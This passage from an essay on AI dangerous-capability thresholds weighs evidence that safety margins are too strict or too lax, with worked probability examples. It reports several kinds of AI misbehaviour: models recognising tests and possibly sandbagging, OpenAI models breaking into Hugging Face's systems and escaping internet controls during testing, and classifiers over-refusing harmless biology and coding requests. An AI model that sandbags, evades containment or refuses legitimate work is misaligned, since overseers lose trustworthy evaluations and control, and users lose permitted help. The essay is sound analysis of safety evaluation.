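Even if a test is much easier than the real task, the cut-off score is too low only if the people who chose it didn't allow for the difference. They can allow for it by raising the cut-off, or by writing harder questions if there isn't enough room left on the scale.

The anonymous biologist doubts that Anthropic's specialists are careful enough to get this right, citing apparent mistakes in BioMysteryBench, a biology benchmark Anthropic has released. One question asks which human organ some data came from, but the genes belong to a mouse. Such mistakes are a fair reason to want the private tests inspected, but they don't show that those tests exaggerate danger. If the answer key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong, so these errors make strong models look weaker.

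The premise also fits biology much better than hacking, because testers can have a model attack real software, as they did with Astra.

### Margins that multiply

Suppose a developer needs three estimates to set a cut-off: how much more ability outsiders will draw out of the model than the testers did, how much the model will improve before the next test, and how much of the help it gives on paper will carry over to a laboratory. The developer asks a different specialist for each. To be careful, each specialist gives a 90th-percentile figure, which has only a 10% chance of being too low. The developer then multiplies the three figures.

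Suppose each factor is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, and that all three logarithms have the same standard deviation, $\sigma$. The 90th percentile of each is $1.28\sigma$ above the middle. Multiplying the factors means adding their logarithms, so the combined figure is $3 \times 1.28\sigma$ above the middle. But if the factors are independent, a high value of one will often coincide with a low value of another, and the standard deviation of the sum is only $\sqrt{3}\,\sigma$. Measured in standard deviations, the combined figure is

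$$z = \frac{3 \times 1.28\,\sigma}{\sqrt{3}\,\sigma} \approx 2.22$$

above the middle, which is about the 98.7th percentile. Each specialist accepted a 10% chance of an underestimate, but together they have accepted only 1.3%, and nobody chose that figure.

If the factors are perfectly correlated, they are all high or all low together, so the standard deviation of the sum is $3\sigma$ and the combined figure stays at the 90th percentile. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, it is at about the 94th. The real factors are probably somewhat correlated. For example, a new prompting technique could help outsiders with the current model and also make the next one stronger.

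#### The same dispute over cancer risks

Economists and risk assessors argued about this in the 1980s. *The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) criticised how the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated cancer risks. The agency's staff chose a cautious value at each stage, from how much of a chemical a factory emitted to how rats compare with people, and usually gave the agency's leaders only the final upper bound. If an estimate is the product of five factors and each is set at twice its expected value, the result is 32 times too high. For one dry-cleaning chemical, using two possible values for each of three factors produced a highest estimate 35,000 times the lowest.

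Their main complaint was that uneven caution leads regulators to set the wrong priorities. Suppose chemical A is twice as dangerous as chemical B, but assessors overstate A's risk by a factor of 2 and B's by a factor of 10. B will then look two and a half times as dangerous as A, and a regulator may ban B, the safer chemical. An AI company could make the same mistake if its biology tests contained larger hidden margins than its hacking tests.

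Nichols and Zeckhauser recommended using the expected value of the risk. If there is a 90% chance that a chemical's risk is 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 10,000, the expected risk is about 2 in 100,000. That is about a fifth of the cautious estimate and nearly twice the most likely one. A society that especially dreads cancer can put a higher value on preventing it without exaggerating how likely it is. The earlier decision rule for safeguards likewise keeps the size of a loss separate from its probability.

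Adam Finkel, then at the research institute Resources for the Future, replied in *Has risk assessment become too conservative* that such critics confuse how unlikely an estimate is with how wrong it is. Many uncertain quantities have a few very large values that pull the average up. In a sample of 5,000 Pennsylvania homes, the average radon level was about 10 picocuries per litre, but only about one house in five had more than that. An estimate of 10 for a random house would probably be too high, but it would still equal the expected value.

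The same can happen with the three specialists. If one standard deviation multiplies or divides each factor by 2.7, their combined figure is about ten times the expected value. If one standard deviation is a factor of 13, the combined figure equals the expected value, even though it is still at the 98.7th percentile. So the less anyone knows about the factors, the harder it is to show that multiplying cautious estimates gives an overly cautious result.

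Finkel also replied that assessors left things out, such as the chemicals people inhale in the shower, and that some of the caution made up for those omissions. He also pointed to about two dozen substances with good data on both animals and people. For these, one research group found that the cautious methods agreed fairly well, on average, with the cancer rates seen in people. AI developers have no comparable data for checking their margins.

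#### Stacked margins in AI

Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4 combined at least two safety margins. As a deliberate precaution, Anthropic judged written plans against a threshold meant for real-world attempts. It then treated a result below that threshold as too close to it.

The safeguards can add another margin. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely benign but that the company's classifiers block anyway. A student's question about cell anatomy may therefore be blocked because of the combined caution of the test, the cut-off and the classifier.

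Still, a multiplied margin isn't necessarily too large. In the earlier worked example, safeguards were worth their cost once the probability of danger exceeded 1.25%. If three specialists each accept a 10% chance of underestimating, their combined chance of underestimating happens to be almost the same.

### Safeguards that stay on

Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, describe why a regulator might choose caution when it is unsure. They argue that the US Food and Drug Administration worries too much about approving a harmful drug and too little about holding back a useful one, partly because it wants to avoid blame.

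An AI company fears blame much as a regulator does, but it also loses customers when it is too strict. Ambiguous results led to more safeguards in each of the precautionary activations, but they have not always done so. Claude Sonnet 4 scored in the middle zone on two virology tasks, and Anthropic released it with ordinary safeguards. METR couldn't get a robust time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol and still judged that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold.

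It is harder to find a developer that has removed safeguards after deciding that a model never needed them. Anthropic's procedures didn't prompt it to check for unneeded safeguards. When a model moved up to stronger safeguards, Anthropic's 2025 policy required a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model didn't need even more, but that assessment did not cover whether the model needed the ones it had just received.

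#### The loosening of Fable 5

The closest case to a withdrawal is Fable 5, over the summer of 2026. Anthropic launched it with almost all biology questions blocked. When a classifier flagged a question, the system passed it to an older, weaker model. In its launch post, Anthropic called the safeguards "stricter than would be ideal" and said it would refine them.

The first change came within days and concerned a limit unrelated to biology. Anthropic had been quietly making the model less useful to people developing other advanced AI models. Willison (2026), a blogger who follows these models closely, relays a Wired report that after an outcry the company apologised and made the limit visible, but did not remove it.

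On 12 June the US government issued an export-control order, and Anthropic took the model offline. The government let it return to some users around the start of July, according to NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026). A restriction really was withdrawn, but it was the government's. The model also came back with a stricter hacking filter, and Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* that the filter flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding.

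In August, Anthropic rewrote its biology classifier's rules and retrained it. In the company's own tests, the system then passed about 85% fewer biology questions to a weaker model. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, calls the change "a rewrite, not a removal". Fable 5 still wouldn't help with virology, toxicology or molecular design. In September, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the company allowed the next version to look for software flaws but not to write attacks that use them.

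Anthropic made both changes without finding that the model was less dangerous than it had thought. It narrowed the biology block because it had built a better classifier. It says the alternative to a broad block was to delay the model's release by weeks or months. The false positives were therefore partly a result of releasing the model earlier, which benefited users who never ask about biology.

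The lack of withdrawals also does not show that the original cut-off was too low. If Opus 4 did not need its safeguards in May 2025 but a stronger model needed them a year later, starting early led to a year of unnecessary restrictions. By the time anyone could have proved the mistake, there would have been little reason to remove the safeguards. The faster models improve, the shorter the period of unnecessary restrictions and the less harm a false alarm does.

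### Eighteen months without a catastrophe

Anthropic put its stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. There has been no publicly known biological attack on the feared scale. The lack of such an attack does not by itself show that the models were never dangerous.

But eighteen months is too short to learn much about a rare event. If catastrophes happened at random twice a year on average, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in eighteen months. By the usual statistical standard, the quiet period rules out only rates above two a year, and nobody predicted a rate that high.

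A survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, as summarised in Longterm Wiki's *Bioweapons Risk*, gives more realistic figures. Experts put the yearly probability of an epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% because of AI. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the models have raised the risk this much and a 50% chance that they have not raised it at all. Bayes' rule shows how far eighteen quiet months should move them:

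| If the models are dangerous | Chance of no epidemic if dangerous | Chance of no epidemic if harmless | Probability of danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards have no effect | 97.8% | 99.6% | 49.5% |
| Safeguards remove four-fifths of the added risk | 99.2% | 99.6% | 49.9% |

Even if the safeguards had done nothing, it would take about 240 years without an epidemic to reduce the probability of danger to 5%. Effective safeguards make the record even less informative, because a dangerous model behind good safeguards would produce almost the same history as a harmless one.

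A critic could reply that some models of similar ability had no such safeguards. OpenAI released o3, which outscored expert virologists, before the company had treated any launch as High. The essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* made a similar point about other companies' models shortly after Opus 4's release. But accounting for these models only moves the calculation from the second row of the table towards the first, a difference of less than half a percentage point.

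Events that are more common than catastrophes would be better evidence. If several groups attempt an attack each year and most fail, police files and records of blocked users would show a change in risk long before the number of epidemics did. Changes in risk are easier to track for hacking, because attacks are frequent enough to count, but the record there is less reassuring. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. This was a real attack, though not the misuse by customers that the safeguards are meant to prevent.

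### The senses in which the charge holds

The most convincing version of the argument is that most alarms are false, at least for biology in 2025. In the laboratory trial, novices gained much less from the models than the written tests suggested, and the results give no reason to think that Opus 4, one of the models they could use, would have enabled them to succeed. But developers expected false alarms, because they set their cut-offs so that they would act on even a small chance of danger.

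The laboratory trial also bears on whether the cut-off was too low given the possible losses. Anthropic's trial of written plans had left roughly a 30% chance that Opus 4's uplift was above 2.8, the highest at which the company considered the risk acceptable. Ho and Berg thought the precaution largely justified at the time. If the pooled estimates from the laboratory follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true uplift was above 2.8 is about 1.5% for a typical task and 0.6% for the core sequence.

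The drop is large, but the two figures lie on either side of the 1.25% at which safeguards became worthwhile in the worked example, so the decision is close. Someone who thinks a biological attack would be ten times as bad as the example assumed should still have applied the safeguards, while someone who thinks it would be a tenth as bad should not have. The calculation is rough, since a model above 2.8 isn't necessarily dangerous and an attacker might use it better than the volunteers did. There is no laboratory result for 2026 models to use in the calculation.

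It is plausible that cut-offs are lower than developers intended, because multiplying margins together would lower them without anyone choosing it. The nearest thing to an admission is Anthropic's statement, quoted in Mint, that it was initially "necessary to be overly conservative" with Fable 5, but the company was describing a deliberate choice about how much its classifiers blocked. To show that a cut-off score was lower than intended, a critic would need to know the separate estimates behind it, how far they are correlated and the margin the company meant to leave. No developer is known to have published all three.

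## The argument that thresholds are too lax

Some critics believe that many cut-off scores are too high, and nobody outside the company can show that a score is low enough without the estimates behind it. The critics argue that testers miss part of what models can do, and that companies make their highest thresholds so hard to meet that they will rarely have to declare one crossed. They also argue that companies revise thresholds as their models approach them, judge their own test results, and plan for slower progress than actually occurs.

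### Abilities that testers don't find

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that tests can put a lower bound on a model's abilities but never an upper one. A model that fails a task with the prompts, tools and training its testers tried might still complete it with others.

Let $s(e)$ be the model's score under an elicitation method $e$. Its full ability is the highest score that any possible method would produce. If $A$ is the set of all methods and $T$ is the set that testers have tried, then

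$$\max_{e \in T} s(e) \;\le\; \max_{e \in A} s(e)$$

Trying more methods can raise a model's measured capability. But evaluators still can't tell how far that measurement is from the model's full capability, because nobody has a list of the methods left to try.

The gap has sometimes been huge. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the instances of one kind of memory flaw in a hacking benchmark. When other researchers gave it better scaffolding, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. Newer models may gain less from scaffolding because developers train them to use tools and work through long tasks. Barnett and Thiergart consider that prediction very uncertain.

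Companies have also left simple methods out of their tests. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic (2026) found that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low. The problem persisted in February 2026. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi writes that Anthropic elicited that model too weakly on a test of whether it could time harmful actions strategically, which undermined the company's confidence in the result. The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with an early version of the model, which thezvi considers enough only for limited automated tests.

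Weak elicitation matters most for rule-out tests. The earlier example, with its 2% probability of danger before the test, assumed that 99% of dangerous models would pass, so that testers almost never fail to bring a dangerous ability out. The table shows how much depends on that assumption:

| Share of dangerous models that pass | Probability of danger after a model fails |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.04% |
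| 80% | 0.8% |
| 69% | 1.25% |
| 50% | 2% |

At 69%, a model that fails still has a 1.25% chance of being dangerous, the level at which safeguards became worthwhile in the example, so failing the test is no longer enough to clear it. At 50%, dangerous models pass no more often than harmless ones, so the result doesn't help tell them apart.

The lack of an upper bound is less of a problem for misuse, because testers only have to draw out more of the model's abilities than attackers can. Testers can use a version of the model that rarely refuses, or train it further on the dangerous task, and an ordinary user can do neither. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers could probably outdo amateurs in this way, though they doubt that current tests are thorough enough. Testers might not outdo a state, and they would lose most of their advantage if someone stole the model's weights. This reasoning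 also fails for a model that acts on its own, since it might use abilities that no human had found.

The lower bound applies only to the tested task, so a high score on an easy proxy can still overstate the danger, as the 2025 laboratory trial with novices suggested.

### Models that recognise a test

A model might also behave differently in a test because it can tell it is being tested. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned this less often than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, did. But in passages of the system card that thezvi quotes, Anthropic says that internal and external analysis suggested the model could often distinguish tests from real use without saying so. The AI Security Institute likewise found that the model mentioned tests less but was better at spotting them when asked. How often a model mentions a test is therefore a poor measure of whether it has noticed the test.

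Anthropic also suppressed the model's internal activity associated with recognising a test. This made the model modestly more likely to follow harmful instructions and assist with misuse, while most other results changed little. This could mean that Opus 4.6 would cooperate more with a real attacker than it did in the tests. Alternatively, suspecting a test may be part of how the model detects misuse, in which case it would be just as suspicious of a real attacker.

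That experiment measured what the model was willing to do. For a capability threshold, the bigger worry is sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly to hide an ability. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 search 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts from Opus 4.6's dangerous-capability tests for signs of it, and researchers checked the ones it flagged. They found no explicit sandbagging. Anthropic acknowledged that this method could easily miss subtle sandbagging that the model never put into words.

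thezvi suggests comparing dangerous abilities with related harmless ones. If a model were excellent at ordinary molecular biology but strangely poor at questions about pathogens, testers would have a reason to investigate. Further training might also bring out a hidden skill, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that this requires examples of the skill, which nobody has for kinds of attack that no human has thought of.

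There is fairly good evidence that models recognise tests, but no comparable evidence that Opus 4.6 hid a dangerous ability. The checks could have caught only a clumsy attempt to hide one, so their negative results are only mildly reassuring.

### When one missing step is enough

Anthropic's upper weapons threshold, CB-2, is met only if the model's help gets a team all the way from designing a novel weapon to deploying it, including checking that the agent works and formulating it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the team might have millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from top programmes, and the weapon must have the potential to do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

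Nobody can ethically test that whole process. A company needs convincing evidence about every relevant step to declare the threshold crossed, but it can declare the threshold not crossed by pointing to one step that the model can't do or that nobody has been able to test. Even careful and honest staff will therefore tend to conclude that a model hasn't crossed the threshold.

Suppose there are four steps, and the evidence makes it 80% likely, independently, that a model can do each one. The chance that it can do all four is $0.8^4$, or about 41%. Staff who declared the threshold crossed only if they thought it more likely than not would not declare it crossed here, even though they thought the model could probably do each individual step.

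Meanwhile, the danger may have risen a great deal. A team with a 20% chance of completing each of the four steps unaided has a 0.16% chance of completing them all. If a model raises the team's chance to 80% on three of the steps and doesn't help with the fourth, the team's overall chance rises to about 10%, which is 64 times as high.

This depends on the team having some chance of completing the missing step. If that chance were only 0.1%, the same help would still make success 64 times as likely, but the overall chance of success would be about 0.05%. The history of biological weapons gives this reply some support, since a lack of know-how delayed the Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk for years.

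Anthropic could also have defined the threshold differently. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes an appendix to the company's October 2024 policy, which set the lower weapons threshold at the ability to significantly assist people with basic scientific training in "obtaining, producing, or deploying" a weapon. Read literally, this wording means that a model could cross the threshold by helping with a single stage.

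A model found to be below a threshold can still have safeguards. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Anthropic still put strict limits on biology in Fable 5 at release. The critics' remaining objection is that Anthropic chose those limits at its own discretion. It had not committed in advance to imposing them for any result below CB-2, so it could choose differently next time.

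### Anthropic's changing policy

Anthropic has changed its policy eight times since September 2023. Some of the changes made it stricter, for example by adding a threshold for automated AI research in 2024 and one for sabotage by AI systems in 2026. Critics are more concerned about changes such as these:

| Version | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A model that can copy itself and survive on its own triggers more testing, no longer stronger safeguards | At the level first considered, the ability wouldn't need them |
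| 2.0, October 2024 | No fixed tests or sixfold buffer, and up to six months between full rounds of testing, up from three | Fixed tests can miss new risks or be too cautious, nobody can predict the right buffer, and frequent rounds left too little time to improve the tests |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests before reaching the current level | Thresholds don't fall naturally into levels |
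| 2.2, May 2025 | Security for dangerous models need not stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and attackers are more likely to get around its refusals |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No pledge to pause, and no separate threshold for automating an entry-level researcher | Given below |
| 3.3, May 2026 | New wording for CB-2 | It matches the feared harm better |

In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time it had a model at the third. It dropped that promise in version 2.1 of its policy, two months before Claude Opus 4 came out. Lovely (2025) pointed out in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that Anthropic was treating Opus 4 as a third-level model without having defined ASL-4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated. Anthropic later added that its current policy did include capability thresholds for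 ASL-4, but Lovely replied that the original promise had also covered the tests meant to warn that a model was approaching them.

Anthropic changed the CB-2 threshold only weeks before judging that Mythos 5 fell below it. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new wording requires a model to be able to stand in for a world-leading specialist. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it sounds like a higher bar. Without the evidence Anthropic used, outsiders can't tell whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the old threshold.

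#### Staff judgement on Opus 4.6

By the time of Opus 4.6, automated tests could no longer establish whether a model was below the 2025 policy's threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling out a crossing was getting harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". thezvi agreed with the decision to release the model under the existing safeguards, but thought the process was breaking down and would not reliably produce the right answer for Opus 5.

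Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI, explains that the company merged its two thresholds for AI research into one, set at the higher level. To cross it, a model had to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic has since reworded this threshold twice. Under version 3.4, a model that fully replaced Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost would cross it. Otherwise, the overall pace of AI progress must double, so AI that only offset a slowdown from other causes would not count.

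If a model had crossed the old threshold, Anthropic would have had to set out the risks of the model pursuing its own aims and explain how it had reduced them to an acceptable level. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic no longer commits to this. But Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, because it did not want to rely only on subjective assessments. The change therefore did little to reduce what outsiders learned about that model, and mainly affected what Anthropic would have to tell them about later models.

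#### The pledge to pause

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if models outgrew the company's safety procedures. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version let it do so if a rival was about to cross one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0 removed the pledge to pause.

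Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, it had found the thresholds far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. This uncertainty also weakened its case for action by governments and other companies. Second, governments had moved slowly and shifted their focus towards competitiveness. Third, a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards needed at the highest levels. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model from the most capable states was not currently possible.

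Anthropic adds in the policy that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful ones could set the pace. It still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead in building a model that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, or if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

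Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and says unilateral pauses were never a main goal. He argues that a pause during a long period of ambiguous evidence would look like crying wolf. He also thinks ambitious but achievable goals lead to more safety work than unreachable ones. As evidence, he says the policy made Anthropic's models harder to trick into helping with weapons.

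Critics who commented on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the change a broken promise. One said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another objected that a promise the company can rewrite at any time is not a commitment. Karnofsky replied that his writing had always allowed for escape clauses and that he had always expected major changes.

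Williams and Freund think dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model that poses unacceptable risks. They would still rather the company drop the pledge honestly than retain one it would have broken, and they point out that Anthropic has not lowered any safeguards already in place.

The timing of the changes is weaker evidence of motive than it looks. A company trying to avoid its own rules would loosen the thresholds its models were approaching, but a company that was learning would also revise those thresholds most, because they are the ones it has tested against. However, a company that was only learning should sometimes find that an existing threshold was too high and lower it. Anthropic's changelog records new thresholds but no case where the company lowered an existing one for this reason.

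### Companies that judge themselves

In the autumn of 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society how far they agreed with 98 statements (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025). The scale ran from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and not everyone answered every question.

| Statement | Average answer |
|---|---|
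| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies may downplay risks to stay within thresholds | 1.44 |
| Panels of different groups should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The last statement had the lowest support in the survey. People in the private sector were also less inclined than others to agree that the limits of current tests make it hard to set and check capability thresholds (0.67 against 1.46).

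The survey shows widespread distrust of a system in which companies set their own thresholds, but not that any company has set one too high. Experts could easily agree that conflicts of interest "can" influence a process, and they answered before any of the precautionary activations of 2025 and 2026. The sample was also not random, as 213 of the 379 people invited did not take part.

Karnofsky's account is stronger evidence because he worked at Anthropic and was defending it. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the upper thresholds would have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

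Part of that pressure is justified, because a company should want much stronger evidence before it pauses than before it adds ordinary safeguards. In the worked example, a pause that cost 40 units and prevented the whole loss of 100 would be worthwhile only if the probability of danger were above 40%, compared with 1.25% for ordinary safeguards. The conflict of interest arises if the company counts only the tenth of the loss that it would bear itself. The pause would then cost 40 units to prevent a loss of 10, so the company would never choose it, even if it were certain of the danger.

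Karnofsky argues that removing the automatic pause makes it easier for staff to be honest about risk. That is plausible, but removing the pause also means that less happens when staff report high risk. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports, and the full policy requires outside review in some circumstances. Williams and Freund consider the reports valuable, but point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

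### Progress that outruns forecasts

A safety margin has to cover any capabilities a model gains before the next test, so setting one requires a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks a panel of experts how fast they expect AI to advance. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) concluded from recent benchmark results that the panel's median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

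In the invented test, safeguards became worthwhile at a score of about 60. Suppose a developer expects its model to gain 5 points between rounds of testing and therefore sets the alarm at 55. A model just below the alarm should reach 60 by the next round, when it would have about a 1.3% probability of being dangerous. If progress is twice as fast as expected, the model will reach 65, and the probability will be 4.8%. Underestimating progress by 5 points makes the risk nearly four times as high, because the probability rises faster as scores approach the danger point.

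Fast progress also makes the best evidence out of date. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, hoping to resolve its doubts about biological risk, but says the results remained ambiguous, partly because stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

Developers may be less likely than the panel to make this error. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the upper thresholds within two years, so they were not relying on slow progress. The institute's conclusion is also based on benchmarks, which are a better guide to danger in hacking than in biology.

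### The Hugging Face intrusion

At least one of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 was rated High for cybersecurity, one level below Critical. The models broke in from inside a test, and a High rating required no safeguards at that stage. If a High model can attack an outside company during testing, OpenAI's threshold for requiring safeguards during development may be too high.

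One real intrusion is also much more informative than eighteen months without a catastrophe. Suppose someone thought there was a 10% chance that models at this level were hard to contain and would cause such an intrusion in one year out of five, and a 90% chance that they would do so only once in a century. A single intrusion within a year should raise that 10% to about 69%. But an intrusion during a test is much weaker evidence about the chance of a disaster on the scale OpenAI calls severe.

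The definition of Critical is also very demanding. Breaking into one company doesn't meet its first condition, which requires attacks on many hardened systems. It might meet the second, since the models attacked a target that nobody had assigned to them, but only if the attack was novel and the target was well defended.

The definition of High, by contrast, already includes automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. A model that helped break into a technology company was doing roughly what a High model is expected to be able to do. In that case, OpenAI rated the model correctly but set requirements for High models that were too weak during development. It could correct this by requiring secure test environments for High models, without changing the definition of Critical or its cut-off score.

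## What safety margins cost and how to lower the cost

Stricter requirements for High models, or a lower cut-off score for any threshold, would put safeguards on more models that don't need them. Whether that trade-off is reasonable depends on how large a burden the safeguards impose and who bears it.

### Refused requests and computing power

The most visible burden falls on users with harmless requests. Anthropic gave its latest figures when it launched Fable 5.1 in September 2026, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* covers two earlier systems. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology site, reported Anthropic's figure for Fable 5's launch and noted that nobody had verified it independently.

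| Safeguards, newest first | Effect on users | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer hacking-related interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, than with Fable 5 | Not given |
| Fable 5 after August 2026 | 85% fewer interventions on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine than at launch | Not given |
| Fable 5 at launch | A weaker model stepped in during fewer than 5% of sessions | Not given |
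| Second-generation classifiers | 0.05% of harmless requests refused | About 1% |
| First-generation classifiers | 0.38% more harmless requests refused | 23.7% |

Some rows count sessions and others count requests, and one session can contain many requests. The rows also cover different topics, since the two older systems guarded mainly against questions about weapons, while Fable 5 launched with almost all of biology blocked. Anthropic achieved part of the latest improvement by changing its rules. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software flaws, so its classifiers let through some requests that they used to stop.

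An average refusal rate also doesn't show which users are refused. Suppose a classifier wrongly refuses 0.05% of harmless requests, and all the refused requests come from the 1% of users who work in biology. Those users would have about 5% of their harmless requests refused.

Safeguards can lower a model's performance too. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is open only to vetted users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Whenever Fable's safeguards were triggered on this test, a weaker model did the task instead. Anthropic thinks this probably lowered Fable's score, though chance could explain part of the gap.

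Developers pay for the extra computing power and may pass the cost on to customers. OpenAI's monitoring is much more expensive than Anthropic's newer classifiers. In August 2026, OpenAI said its monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Constantin called this "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it because the figure doesn't cover all of OpenAI's computing. The monitoring takes more work than checking a chat for questions about pathogens, because it checks every token a model produces and passes anything suspicious to slower systems that examine the model's reasoning and tool use.

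Some of this burden came directly from a precautionary decision. On 7 August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical, so it began to require monitoring whenever anyone ran the model with tools. If OpenAI had concluded on 1 September that Astra fell short of Critical, the false alarm would have led to 25 days of extra monitoring and delayed the work OpenAI had paused.

### Delays and lost ground

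OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". On 18 August, it still had to move many Astra training runs and tests to more secure systems. It was moving safety and alignment research first, which suggests the restrictions had delayed that work too.

In September, OpenAI again stopped training and testing its most capable models after one got around the controls meant to keep it off the internet. That pause lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its requirements slow releases, and said it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic delayed pretraining new models by six weeks, a decision it said was unrelated to any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026),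 a Greek report that relays TechCrunch.

OpenAI's pauses give an idea of how long a company might have to wait if it tightened its safeguards at short notice. But they largely followed failures to contain OpenAI's models, so cautious cut-offs alone don't explain them.

Safeguards also take staff time. In May 2024, about 8% of Anthropic's employees were working on security or closely related work, according to Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved people from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its hacking safeguards.

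A company that waits may also fall behind less careful rivals. InfoCom reports that OpenAI made its September decision without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. According to A News, the company cited the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards. It doesn't appear to have published an estimate of that disadvantage. Most of the harm falls on the company, but some falls on everyone else if a more reckless rival pulls ahead.

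### People who need the blocked abilities

Safeguards can hinder people trying to prevent the harms that worry developers. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic gives both examples to explain why its classifiers struggle to separate medicine from weapons work. In August 2026 it said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company had promoted the model as a tool for drug discovery at its launch, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*.

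Security staff have the same problem. They often do penetration testing, which means breaking into a client's systems with permission to find weaknesses, and Fable 5 blocks it. OpenAI conceded that its limits on Astra would keep agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate work to fix weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). If those weaknesses stay open longer, the safeguards add some risk, and a developer should count that risk among the safeguards' drawbacks.

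A developer can also accept this downside for very little protection. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it find several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models, including some from other companies, could do the same. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests.

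### Rules written in advance

A company could avoid some of these drawbacks by judging each case as it comes up, but pressure to launch can easily sway its judgement. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it had tried to specify in advance which test results would mean an intolerable risk, so that commercial pressure would not lead it to relax its standards. It admitted that this could produce "somewhat crude or arbitrary thresholds", and thought that overly specific requirements were unlikely to last while the research questions behind them remained open. Five months later it dropped its fixed tests and its sixfold buffer.

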